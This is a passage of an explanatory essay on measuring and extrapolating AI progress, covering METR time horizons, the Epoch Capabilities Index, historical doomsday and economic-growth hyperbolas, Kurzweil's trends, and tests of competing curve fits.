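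The 50% threshold matters too. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours but an 80% horizon of only a little over an hour.

### What METR says its chart does not mean

Thomas Kwa, one of the original study's main authors, answers common misreadings in METR (2026). An eight-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person eight hours, not to how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish such tasks much faster. People can't necessarily hand over every task shorter than eight hours, because some work is worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time. Doubling the horizon also doesn't double the degree of automation. Even if a model needs human help half as often, its remaining failures will probably be more complex and take longer to fix.

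The people METR times are also new to the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that would take a new hire or a freelancer about two hours, and somebody who already knew the code might need much less. A thousand one-hour maths problems do not add up to a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can automate every job, because most jobs involve dealing with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score.

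Kwa also asks readers to take the error bars seriously. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. With errors that large, a measured lead of 10 or 20% over the previous model means little. METR trusts the slope of the long-run trend much more than any single point on it.

### How the ECI combines many benchmarks

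The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has no human times in it. It uses item-response theory, the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Each AI model gets a capability score C, and each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A computer finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known results at once. Few models have been tested on every benchmark, but overlaps in which benchmarks they were tested on connect the results. If one model has scores on an easy and a medium test, and another has scores on the medium test and a hard one, their results on the medium test put all three tests on one scale. Elo ratings similarly use shared opponents to compare players who have never played each other.

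The ECI's zero point and the size of its points are arbitrary, as with Elo. A rise from 100 to 150 therefore does not make a model 50% more capable, and asking how long the ECI takes to double makes no sense. We can still ask whether it gains more points per year than it used to. Nguyen and Fithian write that the ECI can include many more benchmarks than time horizons can, because it isn't tied to how long tasks take humans, but that its units are harder to interpret.

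The two measures are closer than they look, even though a steady rise is a straight line in the ECI and an exponential in time horizons. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results and gave each model an ability score on an Elo-like scale. The scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996, where 1 is a perfect match) once they chose the zero point and unit size to fit. A straight line in ability is then an exponential in hours. As in the chess example, whether progress is "really" linear or exponential depends on the choice of scale, so more data won't answer it.

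Their analysis also found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI models. On METR's measure, going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Where difficulty barely rises with task length, horizons can double quickly without much gain in ability, and the chart will show an acceleration that comes from the tasks. Nobody knows whether difficulty would level off again or rise steeply among tasks that take weeks or months.

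### Infinite time horizons

A time horizon, like the number of tasks per failure, can go to infinity as the rate of mistakes approaches zero. Suppose, as a simplification, that an AI system makes fatal mistakes at a constant rate per hour of human work. Its 50% horizon is then 0.69 divided by that rate, or about 7 hours if it makes one mistake in 10 hours and 69 hours if it makes one in 100.

Ord argues that an infinite horizon would show only that the system was perfectly reliable on tasks of any length of the kinds in the benchmark. It might still be bad at learning on the job, learning from few examples, or being creative. Other systems might solve much harder problems with much less compute. Ord also notes that the horizon measures duration rather than speed, so a longer horizon need not mean that AI systems take less time to produce better ones.

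METR accepts that there is a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon, and that growth in horizons must therefore eventually become super-exponential. This is compatible with Ord's view. Horizons might grow super-exponentially simply because AI systems were becoming as dependable as people on long projects. That would matter greatly to the economy, but it would not imply that intelligence was approaching infinity.

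One measure built from METR's data has already come close to diverging to infinity. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaced the fixed 50% threshold with the success rate of METR's human testers. The new horizon was the length of the longest task on which a model was still more reliable than the testers, which is where the two success curves cross. It doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's own measure over the same period. But as a model's curve becomes as shallow as the human one, the crossing point goes to infinity, as it does for two lines that become parallel.

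*Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's curve crossed the human one at about 840,000 years. The measure's author warned readers not to over-interpret the figure, and calculated that the horizon would fall to 35.9 minutes if better-motivated human testers did about twice as well on the longest tasks. The author still thought that human-relative horizons were growing hyperbolically. That may be right, but the measure depends too much on how hard the human testers try to be used for dating a singularity.

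### What the measures leave out

All of these measures fail once models solve nearly everything in the test. If a model had a perfect score on every benchmark, any sufficiently high capability value would fit the ECI formula equally well. Time horizons had this problem in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR later warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on what the model could do.

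Adding harder tasks is the obvious remedy, but it is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks takes 3,200 hours of skilled labour. New tasks also make it harder to compare old results with new ones. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. The change of tasks was one of the main reasons its estimates for existing models moved. A bend in the trend that coincides with a new set of tasks is therefore weaker evidence that the pace of AI progress has changed.

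Errors in the human completion times affect the doubling time less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts raised horizons by 28 to 47%, but every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If every task really took twice as long as METR thought, every horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. But a percentage error that grew with task length would bend the curve. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by giving harder tasks to more skilled people. METR acknowledges that most of its longer tasks have only estimated times, and that it could therefore have misjudged how much progress accelerated in 2025.

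A larger gap is in the kinds of work these measures cover. Programs can check answers in coding and mathematics, so developers can train models on those tasks by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for each correct answer. Epoch AI found its acceleration on measures concentrated in these two fields, and warns that progress may not have sped up where answers are harder to check. The length of the time horizon also varies by field. METR reports that horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and that Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) treats the time horizon as meaningless in fields where the time a task takes a person hardly predicts whether an AI model will succeed at it.

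METR's November 2026 update tested judgement directly. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in *MIT Technology Review*, one task asked models to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had seen a milder version of this weakness in June, when Claude Mythos 5 worked on an open-ended research task and made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize.

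These results matter a lot for claims about an intelligence explosion, since choosing what to test and spotting bad arguments are central to research. But they are weak evidence about the trend, because a count of useful designs stays at zero while the designs improve from hopeless to nearly good enough, and may then rise quickly.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) compares benchmarks with data from inside AI companies. Naam calculates that at 80% reliability, horizons based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. The benchmark horizons are uncertain because Naam estimated them from ECI scores. A constant gap of 33 times would also leave the doubling time unchanged and only delay each milestone by about five doublings. Naam's claim that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October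 is more damaging to the benchmark trend. If the gap keeps widening, progress on real research is slower than the benchmarks imply, and the curve may have a different shape too.

### A checklist for choosing a measure

1. **What does one more unit mean?** An extra hour of human work or a halving of the failure rate is something people can observe. An extra index point needs translating before anyone draws conclusions from it.
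2. **Does the claim depend on the scale?** Plot the measure and its logarithm. If only one of them accelerates, the claim has to include a reason for preferring that one.
3. **What could a system do at the top of the scale?** If the answer is "these tasks, without mistakes", a date at which the measure reaches infinity is not a date for the singularity.
4. **Are the best models near the middle of the test?** Scores close to zero or 100% can hide large changes in ability.
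5. **Did the ruler change?** Look for new tasks, new human testers or new scoring rules around the time when the curve bends.
6. **Do the tasks resemble the work in question?** Coding tests can support a claim about coding. A claim that AI will take over AI research also needs evidence about choosing problems, designing experiments and judging results.

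## See how earlier extrapolations of population, the economy and computing turned out

People fitted accelerating curves to human history long before anyone measured AI models, and several of the dates they calculated have passed. These forecasts are easier to score than forecasts about intelligence, because researchers can count people and money.

### The doomsday equation

In November 1960 *Science* published an article called "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois had collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and fitted a hyperbola to them:

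N(t) = 179 billion/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

N is the number of people and t is the year. The curve goes to infinity at 2026.87, or 13 November 2026. Because p is almost exactly 1, m is about 2, so the population's percentage growth rate is proportional to its size. The curve typically differed from the estimates by only 7%.

The three chose this shape because humans can communicate and work together against nature, and a larger population might do this better. In most species, crowding slows growth because animals compete for food. The three weren't seriously forecasting infinitely many people. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, takes the choice of a Friday the 13th as a sign that they were joking, and the three used their article to argue for limiting families to little more than two children.

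Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) noted in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a month before the date, that the world's population was still finite, and it still is. The formula gives 96 billion people for the start of 2025, but the real number was about 8.2 billion. The table compares the formula with population figures up to 1990 from Kremer's (1993) *Population Growth and Technological Change*, and with rounded modern estimates after that.

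| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) | Formula's yearly growth over the next decade | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| 1970 | 3.3 | 3.7 | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 | 3.1% | 1.4% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 4.6% | 1.3% |

Until the mid-1990s the world held more people than the formula predicted. Stuart Umpleby reported this in a 1987 note in *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found the same for 1994. But the growth rate had peaked at 2.1% in 1968, according to Roodman, and by the 1980s it was well below what the formula required. Anyone who checked growth rates would have seen the formula failing at least a decade before the population totals showed it.

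The population extrapolation failed because people started having fewer children as they got richer. For most of history, better farming had fed more people, but in the twentieth century better technology increasingly led to higher incomes and smaller families. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) reports that births peaked at 146 million in 2012 and had fallen to 132 million by 2025, and that the United Nations expects the population to peak at 10.3 billion in 2084.

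The 1960 article calculated that Charlemagne could have used its formula to predict doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, so a forecaster in 1960 should be able to predict it to within about 10. The formal margin of error was 5.5 years. That margin covered only uncertainty in the curve's constants, not the possibility that growth would stop following the curve, which is what happened.

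### More people, more ideas

Kremer gave the hyperbola an economic explanation. An idea costs the same to invent however many people later use it. If each person has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, so the growth rate of technology will be proportional to population. Kremer then assumed, like Thomas Malthus, that better technology leads to more people instead of higher incomes, because population rises until income per person is back at its old level. Population therefore grows in step with technology, and the result is

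dN/dt = cN²

where c is a constant. This is the 1960 equation with m rounded to 2.

In Kremer's figures, the population growth rate rose roughly in proportion to population. Between 10,000 BC and 1960, population rose about 750-fold, from perhaps 4 million to 3 billion, and its annual growth rate rose about 450-fold, from 0.0045% to 2%. Kremer also compared societies that had no contact with one another, and found that the ones that started with larger populations grew faster in both technology and population. This comparison is better evidence than the curve because it tests the mechanism separately from the overall trend.

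The mechanism can work even if ideas get harder to find. Kremer tried a research equation from the economist Charles Jones in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage. The population growth rate then rises with roughly the two-thirds power of population, so m is about 1.67 and growth is still hyperbolic.

All of this depends on better technology leading to more people. Ord points out that in models of this kind, the exponent on technology alone is often 1 or less, and growth becomes hyperbolic only because another factor, such as population, rises with it. Kremer acknowledged that the simple model misses the recent slowdown, and added a rule that population growth falls once incomes are high, so that better technology no longer leads to more people. In Jones's equation, technology can keep growing at a steady percentage rate only while the number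 of people keeps growing.

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, argues that this explains two facts that seem to conflict: world output has accelerated over the past 10,000 years, yet income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years. On this account, the acceleration ended when extra output stopped leading to a larger population.

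### One curve or a series of steps

The economist Robin Hanson read the same history as a few long exponentials, each much faster than the last. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) fitted three of them to estimates of world output over two million years. In the revised version of 2000, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and the doubling time under industry was approaching 6.3 years. This model had an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best-fitting hyperbola, which went to infinity in 2004.

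The comparison favors the exponentials, because Hanson's model has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has only three. A model with enough adjustable numbers can fit almost any history. The model's forecast for the industrial era has also done badly so far. It had the fast industrial mode overtaking the older economy in 2020 and doubling every 6.3 years, which means growth of more than 11% a year. According to Roodman, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

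Hanson's best-known forecast is of a fourth era. If it sped up growth as much as earlier transitions did, the world economy would double every one to two weeks, or within days according to the abstract of another version of the paper. The date is much less certain. One of Hanson's models gave 1963, 2032, 2066 or 2162, depending on which earlier era the industrial one resembled. The other model, which Hanson preferred, gave 1976 or 1996, both already past. The method could hardly have done better with so few earlier transitions to learn from.

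Growth that speeds up in steps can still lead to a singularity. If growth in each era is about a hundred times faster than in the last, and each era lasts for a similar number of doublings, then each is also about a hundred times shorter, so infinitely many eras fit into a finite time. But a step can come late or not at all, and the data from one era contain no sign of the next.

### A random model with a date of 2047

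Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, made the most careful attempt to fit one curve to the whole record. David Roodman, an economist then at the funder Open Philanthropy, assembled estimates of gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year. Roodman's preferred series starts in 10,000 BC. In simplified form, the model is

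growth rate of Y = sY^(m − 1) + δ + random shocks

Y is GWP, s sets how strongly growth responds to size, and δ is a small constant for depreciation. A shock that shrinks the economy, such as a plague, also slows its later growth, and an early invention speeds it up. When Roodman simulated twenty histories from 10,000 BC, one exploded by 3000 BC and others had not exploded by AD 5000.

An example shows why standard economics leads to this equation. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, investment doubles all four inputs. Doubling the workers, machines and skills doubles output, and doubling the technology doubles it again, so output rises to 4. The economy then has four times as much to invest, so it adds four units of each input instead of one, and each goes from 2 to 6. Output rises to 36, a ninefold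 increase in the second generation after a fourfold increase in the first. Economists usually avoid this result by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate whatever the economy does.

Fitting the equation to data up to 2019 gave an m of 1.55 and a median date of 2047 for reaching infinity, with a standard error of 8 years. It also gave a chance of about 1 in 10^69 that growth would never explode. That figure, like the 1960 margin of error, depends on the equation being right.

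Roodman also tested the model by fitting it, for each date, only to earlier data and checking where the real outcome fell among the simulated ones. Gross world product in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th. Outcomes since 1960 have fallen at low percentiles. So the model underestimated growth during the Industrial Revolution and has overestimated it since 1960. Purely random errors would not come in such long runs.

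The problem is easier to see in the growth rates. Roodman's fitted line reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. A hyperbola through those two points implies growth of 6.4% a year in 2019 and 8.5% in 2026. Actual growth averaged 3.7% from 2000 to 2019, and the world economy has not grown by 8% in any year since. In 2019 the level of output still appeared to fit the curve, even though growth was already far below the rate the curve implied, as had happened with population in the 1980s.

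Roodman does not take 2047 literally. New inventions take time to spread, and that alone prevents infinite output. When he added natural resources that growth depletes, the simulated economy took off and then collapsed to nothing. He concludes that the human economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that AI is the most plausible cause of another explosion. He also fairly objects that economists have no equally simple theory of why growth should stay constant. American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, yet income per person kept growing at much the same pace.

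### Doubts about the ancient numbers

Most long-run studies of world population rely on the *Atlas of World Population History*, which Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (Guinnane, 2021) shows that much of the atlas rests on little evidence. For Burma, the atlas gives figures back to 400 BC, although its only evidence is a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871 on. It gives more than a third of countries exactly the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. Angus Maddison's widely used economic estimates rely heavily on the atlas for the period before 1500.

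Guinnane's most damaging example is McEvedy and Jones's estimate of world population in AD 1, which they defended by saying it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve that everyone agrees" describes population growth. A smooth curve fitted to their figures therefore partly reflects the assumptions behind those estimates.

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC to what seems to be a single speculative paragraph in an older book. He also looked at archaeological data, such as radiocarbon dates, and found no clear sign of hyperbolic growth before the Industrial Revolution. He thinks a single jump in growth rates around that time fits the evidence at least as well as hyperbolic growth does.

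In a reply, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, since a 1.5-fold error in the starting population would change the conclusion. But he argued that discarding them removes only one piece of evidence for acceleration. Growth clearly sped up over several centuries after 1500, when the data are better, and a model with one exponential per era fits that period badly. He also thought that steady acceleration was the simpler hypothesis and should be favored when the evidence is unclear.

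In the comments on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman pointed out that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy (m = 2). Any m above 1 leads to infinity in finite time, so rejecting m = 2 doesn't refute the general claim. Roodman had also checked how errors in the ancient data affected his date. Shrinking all the estimates, by nearly two thirds for the earliest and 1% for the latest, moved it only from 2047 to 2050, and enlarging them in the same way moved it to 2043. This is reassuring about errors that all go in one direction, but it doesn't address Guinnane's objection that the compilers smoothed the path between the few points they knew.

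In Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*, Holden Karnofsky, who has used this history to argue that our century may be the most important ever, calls the data a reasonable but ambiguous fit to accelerating growth. That seems about right for the record as a whole. The reliable part shows that growth accelerated from about 1500 to the middle of the twentieth century, then stopped accelerating. This part is too short to establish whether the acceleration was part of a 10,000-year curve or one large step.

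### Looking for a singularity in today's economy

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, the economist William Nordhaus asked what economic statistics would look like in the run-up to a singularity. He avoided the ancient data. He circulated the paper in 2015 and published it in a journal in 2021.

His answer depends on how easily computing can replace labour and other ordinary inputs. Suppose the price of computing halves. If firms respond by using three times as much, they spend a larger share of their budgets on computing. The fastest-improving input then becomes more and more important, and overall growth speeds up. If firms use only 50% more, computing's share of spending shrinks, and the slow-moving parts of the economy hold growth back, however cheap computing gets.

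If replacement is easy, productivity growth should speed up, and owners of capital, including computers and software, should receive a rising share of national income. The capital stock should also grow faster than output, and information technology should make up more and more of it. Nordhaus concluded that a singularity was not near. Productivity growth in the United States had slowed, and the capital stock had not grown faster than output. Capital's share of income and information technology's share of the capital stock had risen, but too slowly to bring a singularity within a few decades.

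World economic growth hasn't risen sharply since then. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses a historical trend of 2.07% a year as the starting point for its scenarios. In one, AI raises growth steadily to 18% a year by 2045, which would put it above 5% by about 2030. Another is based on a suggestion by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner that growth could reach 30% a year by the end of the decade. Either path would show up in ordinary GDP figures within a few years.

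Nordhaus's signs would probably appear at different times. Building data centres immediately raises investment and the weight of information technology, whether or not the AI proves useful. Productivity is the better test of an economic singularity, but it is a poor early warning of rapid progress in AI itself, because a new technology can improve for years before most businesses change how they work.

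### Kurzweil's computing trend

People were extrapolating technological progress before computers existed. In 1904, the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration", starting from the rate at which coal output doubled (Fisher and Severini, 2025, *Making AI Inevitable*). He later predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns is a more careful version, because he accepts that each technology levels off. Fisher and Severini explain that he expects a new technology to take over each time, producing a series of S-curves, each steeper than the last. Computing had gone through several such changes, from mechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He also extends the pattern back to the first chemical structures after the Big Bang and forward to intelligence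 spreading through the universe. Many critics consider this closer to religion than to science.

Kurzweil made a more specific claim about computing, which can be tested against later evidence. In 2001 he wrote that the computing speed a dollar could buy had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was by then doubling every year. If that acceleration had continued, the doubling time would now be well under a year.

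The doubling time got longer. Epoch AI examined 470 graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, and found that their computing speed per dollar doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. That is a 64-fold improvement over fifteen years, whereas doubling every year would have given a 33,000-fold improvement. Kurzweil's defenders can point out that chips designed for AI gain extra speed by using less precise arithmetic, which standard comparisons may leave out, but this would have to account for a roughly 500-fold difference.

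The compute in the largest AI training runs has nevertheless grown fourfold a year. At the rate Epoch AI found, cheaper chips account for a factor of only about 1.3 a year. The remaining factor of about three must come from developers spending more money and running the chips for longer. So the trend that matters most for AI has been faster than Kurzweil's, but for a different reason. A forecast based on spending depends on how much investors will fund as well as on how much engineers can improve the chips.

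### The milestone chart

Kurzweil's most ambitious evidence is a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". It plots major events, from the origin of life to the personal computer, with years before the present on the horizontal axis and years until the next event on the vertical axis. Both axes are logarithmic. The events lie close to a straight line, so the gaps between them shrink toward the present.

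Critics reply that the choice of events produces the line. Suppose somebody picks events from 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gaps between them are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, which make a straight line on this chart whatever the events were. People remember recent history in more detail, so their lists tend to look like this. A historian in the year 1000 could have drawn a similar line pointing at the year 1000.

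Kurzweil answered by combining fifteen lists from different sources, including encyclopedias and individual scientists, and showing that they all followed roughly the same line. This rules out the possibility that he picked the events to suit his case, but the bias remains because everyone who drew up those lists was looking back from about the same point in time.

An older and simpler example shows how much the choice of a single data point can matter. Roodman describes François Meyer's 1947 "law of acceleration", which was based on four upswings in human development, in 4500 BC, 550 BC, AD 1100 and AD 1750. Each gap is about 40% as long as the one before, so if the pattern continued, the upswings would become infinitely frequent around the year 2190. Without the 550 BC upswing, the same calculation gives a date of about 1835.

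Kurzweil himself objects to extending such lines into the future. This weakens them further, because later events can't contradict a chart that nobody can extend. The case for acceleration then has to rest on series like computing speed per dollar, which researchers measure the same way every year.

### What to check before trusting the next curve

Putting the dates side by side shows how much they depend on when the data stop.

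| Forecast | Quantity | Data up to | Date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot | World population | 1958 | 2026 |
| Hanson's rejected hyperbola | World output | 2000 | 2004 |
| Roodman, using an older series | World output | 2000 | 2022 |
| Roodman, preferred series | World output | 2000 | 2031 |
| Roodman, preferred series | World output | 2019 | 2047 |
| Roodman | World population | 2019 | 2175 |

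Between 2000 and 2019, Roodman's projected date for infinite world output moved 16 years later. If growth were hyperbolic, new data should narrow the range around the same date. If growth is exponential, a hyperbola fitted to recent years will always put infinity the same number of years ahead, so the date moves one year later every year. Refitting the curve as new data arrive is therefore an easy test, and it works for AI benchmarks as well as for GDP.

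Trying other doomsday dates also helps. The blog post *End of the world in 2026?* lets readers adjust the 1960 equation, and reports that a doomsday around 2100, with a different exponent, also fits reasonably well. When dates more than seventy years apart all fit acceptably, the fit is not evidence for any of them.

The population curve could continue only if better technology kept producing more people, and birth rates could have shown that link weakening before the population totals did. Li and colleagues observe that hyperbolic growth has returned as a hypothesis about software. In this version, extra copies of AI systems would take the place of extra people, so falling birth rates would no longer break the feedback loop. Researchers would instead need to check whether better AI systems keep producing enough additional research to make the next improvement arrive sooner.

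Finally, forecasters should fit every rival curve to the same early data and score them all on what came later, over a long enough period. Suppose someone in 1960 had assumed that population would keep growing at the 1950s rate of 1.8% a year. This exponential and the doomsday equation both give 5.6 billion people for 1994, which is almost exactly right. For 2025, the exponential gives 9.9 billion, which is 20% too high, and the doomsday equation is too high by a factor of twelve.

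## Fit the competing curves to AI data and test their predictions

Some forecasts of AI progress are now old enough to score. Most concern METR's time horizons, so it helps to know first how fast those horizons have grown and how reliable the figures are.

### How fast time horizons have doubled

METR published its first estimates in March 2025 and found that the horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. According to Ge and colleagues, METR also tried fitting a straight line and a hyperbola, but the exponential fitted much better than either.

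METR's January 2026 revision, *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimated a doubling time of 196 days over the whole period since 2019, 131 days for models released since 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161), and 89 days for models released since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 and 109 days for the two shorter periods, so changing the tasks was enough to make recent progress look faster. The new tasks lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 by 55% and 11%, which made the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

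In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues used even harder tasks and estimated that the doubling time was about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model was 27 hours.

| Estimate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| METR, March 2025 | Since 2019 | About 7 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2019 | 6.4 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2023 | 4.3 months |
| METR, January 2026 | Since 2024 | 2.9 months |
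| METR, November 2026 | Recent public models | 3.6 months |

A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the January revision, had already estimated tenfold growth, compared with threefold before 2024. It predicted that a slower pace would return in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizable share of compute spending and developers could no longer scale it up so quickly. By November 2026 there was no clear sign of this slowdown. Nor was there one of further acceleration, since 3.6 months lies between the two recent doubling times from January.

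The doubling times are more reliable than the horizons. METR's method treats human completion times as exact. When ErnestScribbler's November 2026 reanalysis accounted for the uncertainty in those times, the confidence intervals for horizons widened by 14%. If METR's times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as individual people typically differ from one another, every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3. In the latest figures, a horizon of 27 hours would become 12 or 62 hours. By contrast, the changes in the doubling time are under 10%, or less than 11 days at the current pace.

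The easy stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could still have distorted the trend, because the best models passed through it just when progress seemed to speed up. On METR's January tasks, the horizon rose from about 5 minutes for GPT-4o in May 2024 to about an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, doubling about every 80 days. It then doubled about every 110 days, reaching 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. These rates are rough because each is calculated from only two models, but they suggest that the easy stretch exaggerated the speed-up without creating all of it, since 110 days is still much shorter than 196.

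### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

The most careful comparison of curve shapes is Epoch AI's study from April 2026, and others could use its method for almost any measure of progress. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a combined score from several mathematics benchmarks, and the score on WeirdML, a coding benchmark. In each curve, y is the measure and t is time in years.

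| Curve | Formula | What it means if y is the log of the time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Exponential growth |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | A jump and a change of pace, with exponential growth on both sides |
| Broken line | One line, or two that meet at a date the data choose | Exponential growth with at most one change of pace |
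| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Slightly super-exponential |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Super-exponential, finite at every date |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Super-exponential, finite at every date |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Double-exponential |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at t₀ |

A curve with more adjustable numbers nearly always comes closer to the data it was fitted to, so Epoch AI scored the curves on data left out of the fit. For time horizons, it fitted all eight curves to the AI models released up to January 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the results of later models. It then added the next model, refitted the curves and predicted again, repeating this to the end of the record. The main score was the typical error over the following six months. Epoch AI also repeated the comparison with single observations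 dropped, and counted any rival that won at least 5% of these trials among the best curves.

Using separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models did best on the three measures that showed acceleration, and the reasoning line rose two to three times as steeply. But several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI says it can't determine a precise growth rate.

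The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight, which the scoring could not remove. Epoch AI chose its shape in 2026, but nobody could have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models before September 2024, when OpenAI released its first one, o1-preview. The broken line is a fairer stand-in for a forecaster of the time because its break comes from the data alone.

WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line predicted it best. On WeirdML, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Developers have not focused their reinforcement learning on work under those conditions, so the acceleration may be confined to the kinds of tasks that companies train for. Alternatively, WeirdML progress may have accelerated too, but the record includes only about a year of models from before the change, which is too little to detect a break reliably.

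### Two hyperbolas that are easy to confuse

Epoch AI's hyperbola is far more extreme than the one in the worked example, where each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. The worked example has a hyperbola in the horizon itself, while Epoch AI fitted one to the horizon's *logarithm*. If both curves reach infinity in four years, then in the first two years the horizon doubles in the worked example, but its logarithm doubles in Epoch AI's fit.

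| Time left | Hyperbola in the horizon | Hyperbola in its logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 1 | 1 |
| 2 years | 2 | 2 |
| 1 year | 4 | 8 |
| 6 months | 8 | 128 |
| 3 months | 16 | 32,768 |

In the middle column, the horizon doubles whenever the time left halves. In the right-hand column, the logarithm of the horizon (minus a constant) doubles instead, so the number of doublings also grows hyperbolically.

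On Epoch AI's scale, the milder curve is a − p·ln(t₀ − t), which is not among the eight. The study therefore never directly tested the curve people usually mean when they say that time horizons are growing hyperbolically. A bad score for Epoch AI's version would not refute the milder curve, and a good score would support a much stronger claim than most people make.

Another reanalysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, did include a curve with a finite-time singularity. It used a Bayesian model, which starts with a range of plausible dates for the singularity and narrows or shifts that range in light of the data. The range hardly changed, so METR's results contained almost no information about when a singularity would happen, if one was coming.

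The same reanalysis compared an exponential, two super-exponential curves and one that levels off. All four fitted METR's results about equally well, but their forecasts differed widely. The exponential, with a doubling time of 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), reached a horizon of 125 years in July 2032 on average, and one of the super-exponential curves reached it in December 2029. The curve that levels off almost never reached it.

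### The argument over *AI 2027*

When several curves fit the data, people choose between them partly on other grounds. The longest public argument about those grounds concerns *AI 2027*, whose timeline forecast gave nearly half the probability to super-exponential growth in time horizons. In June 2025 the blogger titotal published a long critique of the model. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center, later argued that a super-exponential fit to METR's measurements deserved a weight of no more than about 5%, leaving aside the possibility that AI would speed up AI research.

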